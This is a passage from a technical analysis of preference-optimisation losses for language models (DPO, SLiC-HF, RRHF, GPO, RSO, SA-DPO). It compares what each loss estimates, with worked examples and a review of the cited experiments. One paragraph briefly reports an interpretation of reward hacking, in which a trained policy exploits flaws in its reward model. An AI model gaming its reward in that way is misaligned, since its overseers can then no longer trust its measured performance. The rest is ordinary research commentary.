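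Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, go further and claim that DPO's target is not the policy in the original paper. They base this on a comparison with their own method, in which the current policy generates the pairs. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the argument above. Changing the source of the pairs changes how much each pair counts in the average loss, but $\pi^*$ has the lowest possible loss on every pair, so it still minimises the average under any weighting.

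### When preferences are not Bradley-Terry

If the Bradley-Terry premise fails but the others hold, RLHF still fits the reward function with the lowest loss and then looks for its optimal policy. DPO minimises the same loss over implicit rewards, which include one member of every class. On the same comparisons, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is therefore the optimal RLHF policy for the fitted reward, and both methods make the same error because they fit the same wrong model.

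If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time, and labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. RLHF's optimal policy is then the reference policy. DPO's is too, because its loss is lowest when every margin is zero, so neither method learns anything from the comparisons. No Bradley-Terry reward can match all three of these circular preferences, so the best fit also depends on how often each pair appears, and the two methods are certain to agree only if they use the same mix of comparisons.

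The weaker result also needs a best fit to exist. Wills and colleagues show that if a predictor can take any value on each pair, it minimises the logistic loss when it equals the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite if one response always wins. If response B always beats response A, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. For a set of responses to one prompt, a finite and unique fit exists exactly when, however one divides the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that sometimes beats one from the other.

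Real data sets often fail this condition. If each pair is labelled only once, the recorded winner has won every comparison of that pair. With unrestricted models, RLHF's reward gap and DPO's margin would then both grow without limit, and the shared finite optimum that the theorem describes would not exist. The policy developers get therefore depends on when training stops and on how training on one prompt changes the network's outputs on others.

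### Same optimum, different training

Even when the optimum exists, PPO and DPO move towards it differently. DPO's gradient on its stored pairs is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with a weight $\sigma(-\beta\rho_\theta)$ that is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. At the optimum of the running example, the weight is 0.27 for comparisons that B won and 0.73 for those that A won. Since B wins 73% of the time, the updates cancel on average and the policy stops changing. Without the weights, B's more frequent wins would keep increasing the margin indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without them could make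 the model degenerate.

In their main test of optimisation, they trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Over 22 runs with different methods and settings, they measured each policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

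All optima of the KL-regularised objective for the true reward lie on one curve, because each has the highest reward possible at its level of divergence. The gap between DPO and PPO therefore means that PPO fell short of the optimum. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on this task, but it doesn't confirm the derivation, because the preferred continuation in every training pair was the one with the higher classifier score, and no finite Bradley-Terry fit exists for such labels.

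RLHF and DPO can also differ when data are finite. Azar and colleagues describe RLHF as relying on the reward model to generalise to responses that the policy samples, and DPO as avoiding this step. DPO does not score new text with a separate model, but its policy still assigns probabilities to responses outside the data, and it may generalise to them differently from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons.

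Liu and colleagues criticised DPO for training on pairs from models other than $\pi^*$, arguing that the best pairs for estimating $\pi^*$ would come from $\pi^*$ itself. The source would not matter with unlimited comparisons of all responses, but it can when data is limited, because comparisons of responses that $\pi^*$ would almost never generate provide little information about the responses it is likely to generate. Their method trains a ranking model and uses it to accept or reject samples from the fine-tuned model, so that the accepted samples approximate samples from $\pi^*$. They reported better results than with DPO or SLiC.

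### Why SLiC and RRHF looked ungrounded

This derivation allowed Rafailov and colleagues to call DPO a "theoretically-justified approach" to learning from preferences without RL. A few months later, Liu and colleagues described SLiC and RRHF by their losses, and DPO by the objective it solves and the optimal policy it estimates.

The derivation also settles design choices that were made by experiment or convention in SLiC-HF and RRHF, such as how to treat length. SLiC-HF leaves long responses at a disadvantage, which RRHF removes by averaging log-probabilities over tokens. DPO instead subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, so every margin starts at zero regardless of length. It still uses total log-probabilities, which measure how likely the policy is to write each response. DPO also needs no preset target margin such as SLiC-HF's $\delta = 1$, because once $\beta$ is fixed, the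 proportion of labellers who prefer each response determines the best margin.

Rafailov and colleagues also extended DPO to ranked lists, the kind of data RRHF uses. They replaced Bradley-Terry with the Plackett-Luce model, in which people pick a response as best with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then pick from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. The prompt constant cancels at every pick, so the resulting loss for complete rankings has the same justification as the pairwise loss.

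Neither SLiC-HF's loss nor RRHF's contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so this derivation does not produce them, and neither has a $\beta$ that links it to a particular KL penalty. Compared with DPO's loss, theirs looked like sensible heuristics, with no statement of which policy they would produce. This comparison somewhat favoured DPO, because its guarantee assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, while all three methods were used with limited data and imperfect training. One can also find the policy that minimises a loss by calculating it directly from the loss, without deriving the loss from an objective.

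## What each preference loss estimates

Treating each comparison as a classification problem helps show what SLiC-HF and RRHF estimate. Their losses are among the best known of the classification losses that statisticians have studied for decades.

### Preference learning as classification

A reward model can be treated as a binary classifier, which predicts which of two labels an example has. Each example is a pair of responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, labelled $+1$ if the labeller preferred $y_1$ and $-1$ if not. The model predicts the label by the sign of $r(y_1) - r(y_2)$. The natural measure of error is the 0-1 loss, which counts wrong predictions, but gradient descent can't minimise it because it is flat except for a jump at zero. Training therefore minimises a substitute $f(z)$, where $z$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. A useful substitute is large when $z$ is negative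 and small when $z$ is positive.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several RL-free methods differ mainly in their choice of $f$. They started from a general loss for a reward model, $\mathbb{E}[f(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))]$, and replaced the reward gap with $\beta\rho_\theta$, just as in the derivation of DPO:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\rho_\theta)\big].$$

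Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) is a family of methods that differ in their loss function. The logistic loss gives DPO, and the squared loss gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed. The hinge loss gives a version of SLiC that, unlike the original, subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities and omits the supervised term.

Other classification losses led to new methods. Tang and colleagues tried the exponential loss from the AdaBoost algorithm, a truncated squared loss that stays at zero once $z$ exceeds 1, and the Savage loss, which is robust to outliers. They describe the family as convex, but the Savage loss is not convex, since it never exceeds 1 and a convex function with an upper bound on the whole line must be constant. This does not affect their main theorem, which does not depend on convexity.

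### The same optimum as which RLHF?

Tang and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the equivalence between DPO and RLHF to every loss $L_f$ in the family. The policy that minimises $L_f$ is the optimal policy of the KL-regularised objective for a reward function fitted by minimising the same $f$ on the same comparisons. The proof is the same as for DPO because, for any $f$, choosing a policy is the same as choosing a class of equivalent rewards. It assumes nothing about how people choose, but it requires that the policy can represent any distribution and that a minimum exists.

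Theorem 1 shows that minimising the hinge version of $L_f$, which is SLiC with a reference policy, gives the same policy as an RLHF pipeline that fits its reward model with the hinge loss. Standard RLHF fits its reward model with the logistic loss. How good the hinge-loss policy is depends on the reward that the hinge loss produces, which the theorem does not cover.

### The best score gap for a single pair

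Suppose that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, and let $z$ now be the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$. With unlimited data, the average loss on this pair is

$$p\,f(z) + (1-p)\,f(-z).$$

The loss is consistent if the $z$ that minimises this average is always positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. Tang and colleagues use a classical result from the classification literature: a smooth convex $f$ is consistent if $f'(0) < 0$, meaning that the loss falls as $z$ increases through zero. This is because the slope of the average loss at $z = 0$ is $(2p-1)f'(0)$, which is negative when most people prefer $y_1$, so the minimum must be at a positive $z$.

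Consistent losses need only get the sign of the gap right, so they can give widely different estimates of its size. The figures below were calculated directly from the formulas and are not results from Tang and colleagues' paper.

| Loss | $f(z)$ | Best $z$ for $p$ between ½ and 1 | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.41 | 2.20 |
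| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | $2p-1$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Hinge (SLiC with a reference policy) | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero-margin hinge (RRHF's ranking term) | $\max(0, -z)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | $\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0,1-z)^2$ | $2p-1$ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.41 | 2.20 |

For the logistic, squared, exponential, truncated squared and Savage losses, the best gap grows with the majority, so one could calculate the preference probability from it. For the hinge loss, the best gap is 1 for both a bare majority and a 99% majority. While $z$ is between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is $1 - (2p-1)z$, which falls as $z$ rises. Beyond 1, only the comparisons that $y_1$ lost still contribute, and the average is $(1-p)(1+z)$, which rises. On a single pair, the hinge loss therefore recovers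 only the order of the two responses.

This changes the policy. In the running example, the reference policy makes B 0.6 times as probable as A. With $\beta = 1$, DPO makes B 0.9 times as probable as A if B wins 60% of comparisons, and 5.4 times as probable if B wins 90%. The hinge version makes B 1.63 times as probable in both cases, which is correct under Bradley-Terry only if B wins 73% of comparisons. This may not matter to someone who only wants the better response to score higher, but the KL-regularised objective trades reward against distance from the reference policy, so it depends on the size of the reward gap. The hinge version moves the policy too far when the majority is narrow and not far enough when it is large. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because it rescales all the gaps by the same factor.

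The hinge loss does have an advantage when labellers never disagree about a pair, or when the data contain only one label for it. The logistic loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, while the hinge loss reaches zero at a gap of 1 and the squared loss is lowest there. Neither an infinite gap nor the arbitrary gap of 1 is a sensible estimate of anything. Tang and colleagues link this difference between the losses to how strongly each one keeps the policy near the reference.

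RRHF's ranking term does not meet the condition for consistency because $f'(0)$ does not exist. The slope of $\max(0,-z)$ is −1 just to the left of zero and 0 just to the right. If labellers sometimes disagree about a pair, the average loss is zero when the two scores are equal and positive otherwise, so a tie minimises the loss even when 90% of labellers prefer the same response. If a reward model does the ranking, as in RRHF's main experiments, it always ranks a given pair the same way, and the loss is zero whenever the preferred response scores at least as high as the other. A model that gave every response to a prompt the same score would therefore have a ranking loss of zero, so only the supervised term can train the model to score good responses strictly higher.

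### When the gaps have to add up

The consistency result applies to a model in which $z$ can take any value for each pair, independently of the other pairs. A reward model is more constrained because it gives each response one score. For any three responses, the score gap between the first and third must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. A policy's implicit rewards have the same constraint. Tang and colleagues only conjecture that some of the theory carries over to such models when preferences are close to Bradley-Terry.

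For the hinge loss, it can fail even when preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Take three new responses, where people prefer the first to the second 60% of the time and the second to the third 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then requires them to prefer the first to the third about 78% of the time. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, a calculation gives these best-fitting gaps:

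| Gap | True reward | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minus second | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Second minus third | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 1 |
| First minus third | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 1 |

The hinge loss gives the first two responses the same score, so the policy would keep the reference policy's ratio between them, although 60% of people prefer the first. Raising the first response's score would lower the loss on its comparisons with the second by 0.20 per unit. But it would also push the gap between the first and third past 1, where the loss on their comparisons would rise by 0.22 per unit because the third wins 22% of them.

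The margin here is narrow, and the failure doesn't always occur. In the original running example, the hinge loss gives gaps of 1, 1 and 2, which happen to match the true gaps. Still, SLiC's loss can be relied on to recover the order of preferences only for pairs considered separately.

The squared loss shrinks the gaps between rewards but keeps the responses in the same order. When comparisons are spread evenly across responses, the best-fitting reward for a response depends only on its average chance of beating another response in the data. Tang and colleagues note that this holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

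### How much does RRHF's ranking term contribute?

If ties satisfy the ranking term, removing it might make little difference, while removing the supervised term should matter a lot. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested both removals in *Learning from Saturated Data*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on long chains of additions and subtractions that it solved at most a quarter of the time. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and ranked them by pairwise comparison. They used a variant of RRHF that gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in quality, though dropping these weights barely changed the results.

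The method reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the best-ranked solution when the ranking term's weight is zero. Adding the ranking term raised pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, by at most about 1.1 percentage points, at a weight of 0.01. It raised pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct, by at most 1.5 points. Weights of 0.5 and 1 (the original RRHF weight) made the results worse.

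Removing the supervised term instead cut pass@1 from 39.75% to 6.69%, below the model's 10.63% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the correct solutions reached 30.19%, and most of RRHF's advantage over it seems to have come from choosing which solution to imitate.

This fits the calculation but is a fairly weak test of it. The model was a poor judge of its own solutions. On easier problems of the same kind, its rankings correlated only weakly with those of a much larger model (0.15 on average), and Hiss and colleagues acknowledge that a better judge might make the ranking term more useful. They didn't repeat these tests on the easier problems, which their paper mainly studied. A single small model doing arithmetic may also be a poor guide to how RRHF behaves on human preferences between chat responses.

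SLiC's supervised term seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues dropped it from their experiments because it did not significantly improve the results. This is plausibly because a hinge loss with a positive margin still pushes two tied responses apart, so it provides a training signal without the supervised term. The tasks were too different for this to be more than a suggestion.

### Logistic regression, support vector machines and the source of the pairs

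Liu and colleagues described DPO as logistic regression, meaning a classifier that predicts the winner of a comparison from the log-ratio margin, with a fixed slope and no intercept. They likened SLiC to a support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible, but called it only "almost" an SVM because of its supervised term and its knockout tournaments. They also proposed a normalised hinge loss, which subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities, as the proper SVM counterpart of DPO. This loss later became the hinge member of GPO.

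Their own method, statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), changes the training pairs rather than the loss. It approximates samples from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by drawing from the fine-tuned model and discarding some of the draws:

1. Train a ranking model on human comparisons, and turn it into a reward by taking the log-odds that a response beats a fixed baseline response.
2. Sample candidate responses from the fine-tuned model.
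3. Accept each candidate with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted.
4. Pair up the accepted responses, let the ranking model pick a winner in each pair, and train on the results.

In the running example, with $\beta = 1$, the algorithm accepts B whenever it appears, A 37% of the time and C 14% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives the probability that each response is the first one accepted. The results are 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C, which are exactly the probabilities under $\pi^*$. With a very large $\beta$, the algorithm would accept everything, and with a $\beta$ near zero, it would accept only the best candidate. Some RLHF projects also use the name rejection sampling for this simpler procedure of keeping only the best candidate.

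In practice, the procedure only approximates this. Liu and colleagues drew 64 candidates per prompt and kept 8, but their proof assumes that the number of candidates goes to infinity. They also sampled at a reduced temperature and from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so the candidates came from a sharpened version of the fine-tuned model. The target is the optimal policy for the ranking model's reward, which differs from the optimal policy for people's true preferences.

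They trained a 770-million-parameter model with every combination of three losses and three sources of preference pairs to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. The table shows the percentage of each trained model's responses that PaLM 2-L, a larger language model, preferred to the target response in the fine-tuning data.

| Task | Loss | Human comparisons | Pairs from the fine-tuned model | RSO pairs |
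|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | Logistic | 67.7 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| TL;DR summaries | Plain hinge | 60.5 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| TL;DR summaries | Normalised hinge | 66.6 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| Helpful dialogues | Logistic | 24.0 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| Helpful dialogues | Plain hinge | 15.7 | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| Helpful dialogues | Normalised hinge | 22.9 | 36.0 | 38.6 |

DPO is the logistic loss applied to human comparisons. On those comparisons, subtracting the reference policy's log-probabilities raised the hinge loss's win rate on TL;DR from 60.5% to 66.6%, within about a point of DPO. Omitting the reference policy therefore seems to have lowered SLiC's win rate much more than using a hinge loss instead of a logistic one, even though the two losses estimate very different things. Human raters found no clear winner between models trained on RSO pairs with the logistic loss and with this normalised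 hinge loss.

Tang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with all six of their losses. They trained summarisation models on labels from an 11-billion-parameter preference model and used it to judge the results. After a search over $\beta$, the losses reached similar peak win rates, but the squared losses did best at a $\beta$ of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. Comparing the losses at a single $\beta$ could therefore easily make some look better than others only because they differ in scale.

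On TL;DR with human comparisons, PaLM 2-L ranked the plain hinge loss below DPO, while two reward models ranked it above. One was the reward model used in training, and the other was a stronger model that Liu and colleagues had trained on the same human data. They interpreted the disagreement as reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward model. That is reasonable, but it depends on PaLM 2-L being closer to human judgement than two models trained on human judgements.

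RSO pairs gave the best win rate for every loss on both tasks, and with the logistic loss on TL;DR they raised it from 67.7% to 71.9%. It is less clear that approximating $\pi^*$ caused the improvement. On the dialogues, nearly all the improvement over DPO came from switching to the fine-tuned model's own responses, and rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. In both cases, an 11-billion-parameter ranking model also labelled the pairs, so the small policy was learning from a much larger model.

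With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the total gain on TL;DR shrank to one point (85.0% to 86.0%), though the gain on the dialogues was still 17 points. With the small policy, a tournament among all 64 candidates, without rejection sampling, reached 71.1% on TL;DR, close to RSO's 71.9%.

Human raters were more favourable to RSO. Shown three summaries from models trained with the logistic loss, they picked the RSO model's summary 48% of the time, the DPO model's 21%, and that of the model trained on the fine-tuned model's pairs 10%. PaLM 2-L's ratings put the last two in the opposite order, which is another reason to give little weight to small differences in the table.

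### Does a consistent loss need a margin?

In the classical theory, the model can assign any score to any pair. Mohri and Zhong (2026) conclude in *Mind the Gap* that when the scores come from a restricted class of models, such as neural networks, DPO's loss and the other standard losses are inconsistent unless something enforces a margin between the scores. If they are right, this would undermine the reward modelling step of RLHF as much as it undermines DPO, because both use the same loss.

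The theorem makes three assumptions about the class of models. First, for any pair of responses, some model in the class ranks them correctly. Second, some model in the class gives every response a score of zero. Third, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under every model in the class. Mohri and Zhong call this third property equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the usual definition. They have in mind pairs of responses that are near-synonyms.

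They then consider guarantees that, for every data distribution, a model whose average loss is within $t$ of the best in its class has a ranking error rate within $\Gamma(t)$ of the best in its class. A useful $\Gamma(t)$ would go to zero as $t$ does. They prove that under these assumptions $\Gamma(t)$ is at least 1 for every $t$. This bound guarantees nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1.

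The proof uses a single pair of near-synonyms, one of which people always prefer. Suppose that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than 0.01. A model that scores everything zero has a logistic loss of 0.693 on this pair, and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.688. But the first model has an error rate of 1, because the proof counts a tie as a mistake, and the second has an error rate of 0. As the synonyms get closer in meaning, the difference in loss approaches zero while the difference in error rate stays at 1.

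The mathematics is correct, but Mohri and Zhong overstate what follows from it. Their abstract claims that "Minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high." In their example, however, the loss stays at about 0.69, and only its distance from the best achievable loss becomes small. A logistic loss that approaches zero forces the error rate to zero, because every misranked or tied pair has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. An average loss of 0.1 means the model gets at most 14% of comparisons wrong. This bound contradicts the abstract, though it is of little use when labellers disagree, because the loss then can't get very low.

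It is also not obvious that language models satisfy the third assumption. Mohri and Zhong argue that they do because they are continuous functions, but two different responses are different sequences of tokens, and a network with unbounded weights can make one more probable than the other by any factor. Mohri and Zhong rely on this themselves when they prove that DPO's loss is consistent on a finite data set with no conflicting labels. Their proof assumes that the model can rank every pair in the set correctly and can multiply its logits (the raw outputs that determine token probabilities) by any factor. If a class of models can rank any pair correctly and scale its scores without limit, no pair of responses has scores that stay close under every model in the class. The negative theorem therefore applies only to models with some limit on their scores. A short fine-tuning run might impose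 such a limit in practice, but that would need a separate argument.

The proposed remedy is to replace $f(z)$ with $f(z - \gamma)$ for some margin $\gamma > 0$, so that a pair has to clear the margin before its loss becomes small. Mohri and Zhong prove a bound on the ranking error for this shifted loss, but the bound has an extra term that measures how far the model class falls short of achieving the margin. For the pair of near-synonyms, where no model can achieve a meaningful margin, the extra term is close to 1 and the bound is as uninformative as before. The negative theorem also applies directly to the shifted loss, since its proof requires only that the loss is continuous and never increases with $z$. The margin helps when the models can achieve it, but the theorem was not a problem for those models.

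A margin also moves the estimated reward gaps away from their true values. With the logistic loss and a margin of 1, the gap that minimises the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.73 for a pair with a 60% majority, and from 2.20 to 3.10 for a pair with a 90% majority. The resulting policy therefore no longer optimises the RLHF objective for the true reward.

Mohri and Zhong recognise that a uniform margin makes little sense for responses that mean the same thing. Their method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), makes the margin proportional to the distance between the two responses, which can be measured between their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). They compared it with DPO and with SimPO, which drops the reference policy and uses a fixed margin.

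On UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with AI-generated ratings, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with SA-DPO ranked 79.0% of clearly different pairs correctly, compared with 78.0% for SimPO and 76.6% for DPO. The gaps were larger on the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, where SA-DPO scored 70%, SimPO 65% and DPO 59%. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, an automatic judge preferred SA-DPO's responses to DPO's 58.5% of the time.

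These gains are respectable, but the controlled experiments that should explain them are puzzling. In one, Mohri and Zhong trained on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, for which SA-DPO should require very little separation. SA-DPO ended with a score gap of about 6.3 and DPO with 1.7. In another, a cubic version of the hinge loss reached 99.7% ranking accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data, while DPO reached only 71.6%. Liu and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter ranking model correctly ranked about 70% of held-out pairs from the helpful part of the same data. The 99.7% therefore very probably measures how well the model fitted its training pairs, and such a close fit to noisy labels is not clearly an advantage.

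None of the experiments included SLiC, although Mohri and Zhong present their theory as a foundation for its margin. Their negative theorem also covers SLiC's loss, because a hinge with a fixed margin is still continuous and never increases. But the margin gives SLiC a simple guarantee that RRHF's ranking term lacks. With a margin of $\delta$, every misranked or tied pair has a loss of at least $\delta$, so a low average loss limits the number of mistakes. RRHF's term has a margin of zero, so ties have zero loss and there is no such limit.

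For the hinge loss with a reference policy, the margin only sets the scale of the scores, because multiplying it by some factor has the same effect on the optimum as dividing $\beta$ by that factor. Zhao and colleagues required a log-probability gap of 1 in SLiC-HF, while Liu and colleagues' default setting was equivalent to a gap of 20. The theory gives a reason to prefer either gap to zero, but no way to choose between them.

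## What SLiC and RRHF optimise without a reference policy

The theorem that connects SLiC to RLHF applies to a modified SLiC that adds a reference policy and drops the supervised term. Liu and colleagues' normalised hinge loss has the same two changes. The published SLiC-HF and RRHF losses have a supervised term and no reference policy.

Later papers often blur this difference. *RAINBOW PO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than ten RL-free losses, lists the fine-tuned model as SLiC-HF's reference policy, although the loss has none. It also sets the supervised term aside when it places SLiC in Tang and colleagues' family. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) correctly shows no reference policy, but it applies the supervised term to the preferred response in each pair. SLiC-HF originally applied that term to a human-written summary or to the best of the model's own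 samples.

Leaving out the reference policy changes what the policy learns from a pair. In the running example, the reference policy already makes A 2.5 times as probable as C. On a pair where A is preferred, SLiC-HF's hinge loss starts at 0.08 and reaches zero when A is 2.7 times as probable as C. If the loss is normalised by the reference policy, it starts at 1 and reaches zero when A is 6.8 times as probable.

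A difference in length makes the gap in log-probability much larger. In the earlier example of a 20-token and a 40-token response, the shorter one's log-probability is higher by 13.9, while the margin is only 1. If labellers prefer the shorter one, SLiC-HF's ranking term is zero for that pair, so the model learns about length mainly from pairs where labellers preferred the longer response.

This may be one reason why SLiC-HF's summaries grew longer. The fine-tuned model's summaries averaged 23.6 words, compared with about 38 after sample-and-rank training and 41 after direct training. It can't be the only reason, because the PPO model Zhao and colleagues used for comparison also wrote longer summaries than its starting model (33.0 words compared with 24.6).

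### Entropy in place of the KL penalty

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, repeated the complaint of 2023, describing SLiC and RRHF as "purely based on intuition", and then tried to fix the problem. They derived SLiC from the objective

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \gamma H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\pi(y \mid x).$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when every response is equally probable. If there are $N$ possible responses, it equals $\log N$ minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. A bonus for entropy is therefore the same thing as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and the earlier derivation of $\pi^*$ carries over:

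$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}}{Z(x)}, \qquad r(x,y) = \gamma\log\pi^*(y \mid x) + \gamma\log Z(x).$$

The next step is the one that produced DPO. A reward model with a hinge loss minimises $\max(0, \delta - r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))$. Substituting the expression for the reward cancels $Z(x)$ and gives

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

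With $\gamma = 1$, this is SLiC-HF's ranking term. For the running example, the table compares the optimum of this objective with RLHF's.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum with entropy, $\gamma = 1$ | RLHF optimum, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The hinge loss happens to recover the true reward gaps in this example, so the fourth column is the policy that minimises SLiC's ranking term. This policy gives C, the worst response, almost twice as much probability as RLHF does, because the ranking term does not account for the low probability the reference policy gives C. It scores 1.29 on the RLHF objective, slightly below the maximum of 1.33. The difference is small because the reference policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is fairly close to uniform.

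The derivation is sound, but it applies to the reward that the hinge loss fits, which usually differs from the true one. It also leaves $\gamma$ undetermined. Only the ratio of $\delta$ to $\gamma$ affects the minimum, so SLiC-HF's margin of 1 is compatible with any amount of entropy if the scale of the rewards changes to match. The derivation does not cover the supervised term, which Mao and colleagues omit.

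Their treatment of RRHF is weaker. They set $\gamma = 1$ and the margin to zero, and drop both the division by length and the supervised term. With a zero margin, $\gamma$ only multiplies the loss by a constant, so the value 1 is arbitrary. A constant reward minimises this loss, and its optimal policy gives every possible text the same probability. If the ranking never contradicts itself, any reward function that matches it also minimises the loss, and the derivation doesn't determine which one is used. The derivation therefore gives RRHF an objective but barely constrains the resulting policy.

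Mao and colleagues also trained 2.8-billion-parameter models to compare each baseline with their own method, which makes log-ratio margins proportional to reward gaps. On Anthropic's dialogues, a public reward model scored their method above RRHF in 83.7% of cases, above SLiC in 81.1% and above DPO in 58.7%. They attribute DPO's better result to its KL penalty. But PPO also has a KL penalty and lost to their method in 77.8% of cases, so other factors must matter too.

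The SLiC baseline may also have had a poorly chosen margin. The paper lists $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 1$. Under its own SLiC formula, these values would require a log-probability gap of 20, compared with 1 in SLiC-HF. Liu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for the value of a reference policy because they changed little besides the reference policy.

### Why a uniform reference is a strange target

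A uniform reference is harmless over three responses but close to absurd over all possible text. Ziegler and colleagues' model could write more than $10^{112}$ different continuations of 24 tokens. Even on the generous assumption that $10^{30}$ of them make sense, nonsense outnumbers sense by $10^{82}$ to one. At $\gamma = 1$, sensible text would then need a reward about 189 higher than that of nonsense to receive even half of the total probability.

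Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 5 means that people choose the better response 99.3% of the time, and SLiC-HF's hinge loss falls to zero at a gap of 1. With gaps this small, a policy that maximised reward plus entropy would write random tokens. It would also write as many of them as possible, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by about 50,000. The reward would have to fall by about 10.8 per token to offset this. Without a limit on length, there is no uniform distribution over all texts.

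RLHF avoids this problem because its reference policy already gives nonsense a tiny total probability. SLiC-HF's models don't write nonsense either, because they start from a fine-tuned model, train on fluent responses and stop after a limited number of steps, while the supervised term keeps sensible text probable. The entropy objective can't be the reason, so it explains the form of the ranking term much better than it explains the trained policy.

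### Probability per token

RRHF scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so responses with equal scores can have very different probabilities. At an average of −1 per token, a 10-token response has a probability of $e^{-10}$, while a 20-token response has a probability of $e^{-20}$, which is about 22,000 times smaller.

The theorem behind the entropy derivation doesn't cover this score. It allows the strength of the entropy bonus to vary between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. One can still do the calculation with each response's contribution to the entropy divided by its length $|y|$. The optimal policy then satisfies

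$$\frac{\log\pi^*(y \mid x)}{|y|} = \frac{r(x,y) - c(x)}{\gamma} - \frac{1}{|y|},$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In a comparison of two responses, $c(x)$ cancels but the last term does not. For lengths of 10 and 20 tokens it leaves a difference of 0.05, and for longer responses it leaves less. So RRHF's score is nearly, though not exactly, what one would derive from an objective that rewards the average surprise per token instead of the total. That objective has the same trouble with nonsense as ordinary entropy.

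Length normalisation has practical support. DPO-trained models often write longer answers than either response in their training pairs, and automatic judges tend to score longer answers higher. In *RAINBOW PO*'s experiments, dividing DPO's log-ratios by length made answers shorter on average at every value of $\beta$ tested. This version of DPO keeps the reference policy, unlike RRHF's score.

A margin helps SimPO, which has no reference policy, but in the same experiments adding a margin to DPO steadily made the results worse. Zhao, Winata and colleagues propose that SimPO's margin stands in for a reference policy that already scores the preferred response higher by a fixed amount in every pair. This explanation would also fit SLiC-HF's margin.

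However, the imagined policy usually can't exist. If it scores B above A and A above C, each by the margin, it must score B above C by twice the margin rather than by the same margin. A constant margin can have the same effect as a reference policy on isolated pairs, but not on all pairs from a ranking of three or more responses.

### Does SLiC's supervised term act as a KL penalty?

Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF's supervised term with RLHF's KL penalty. In support, they noted that a KL term had been tried in the original SLiC work and had performed similarly.

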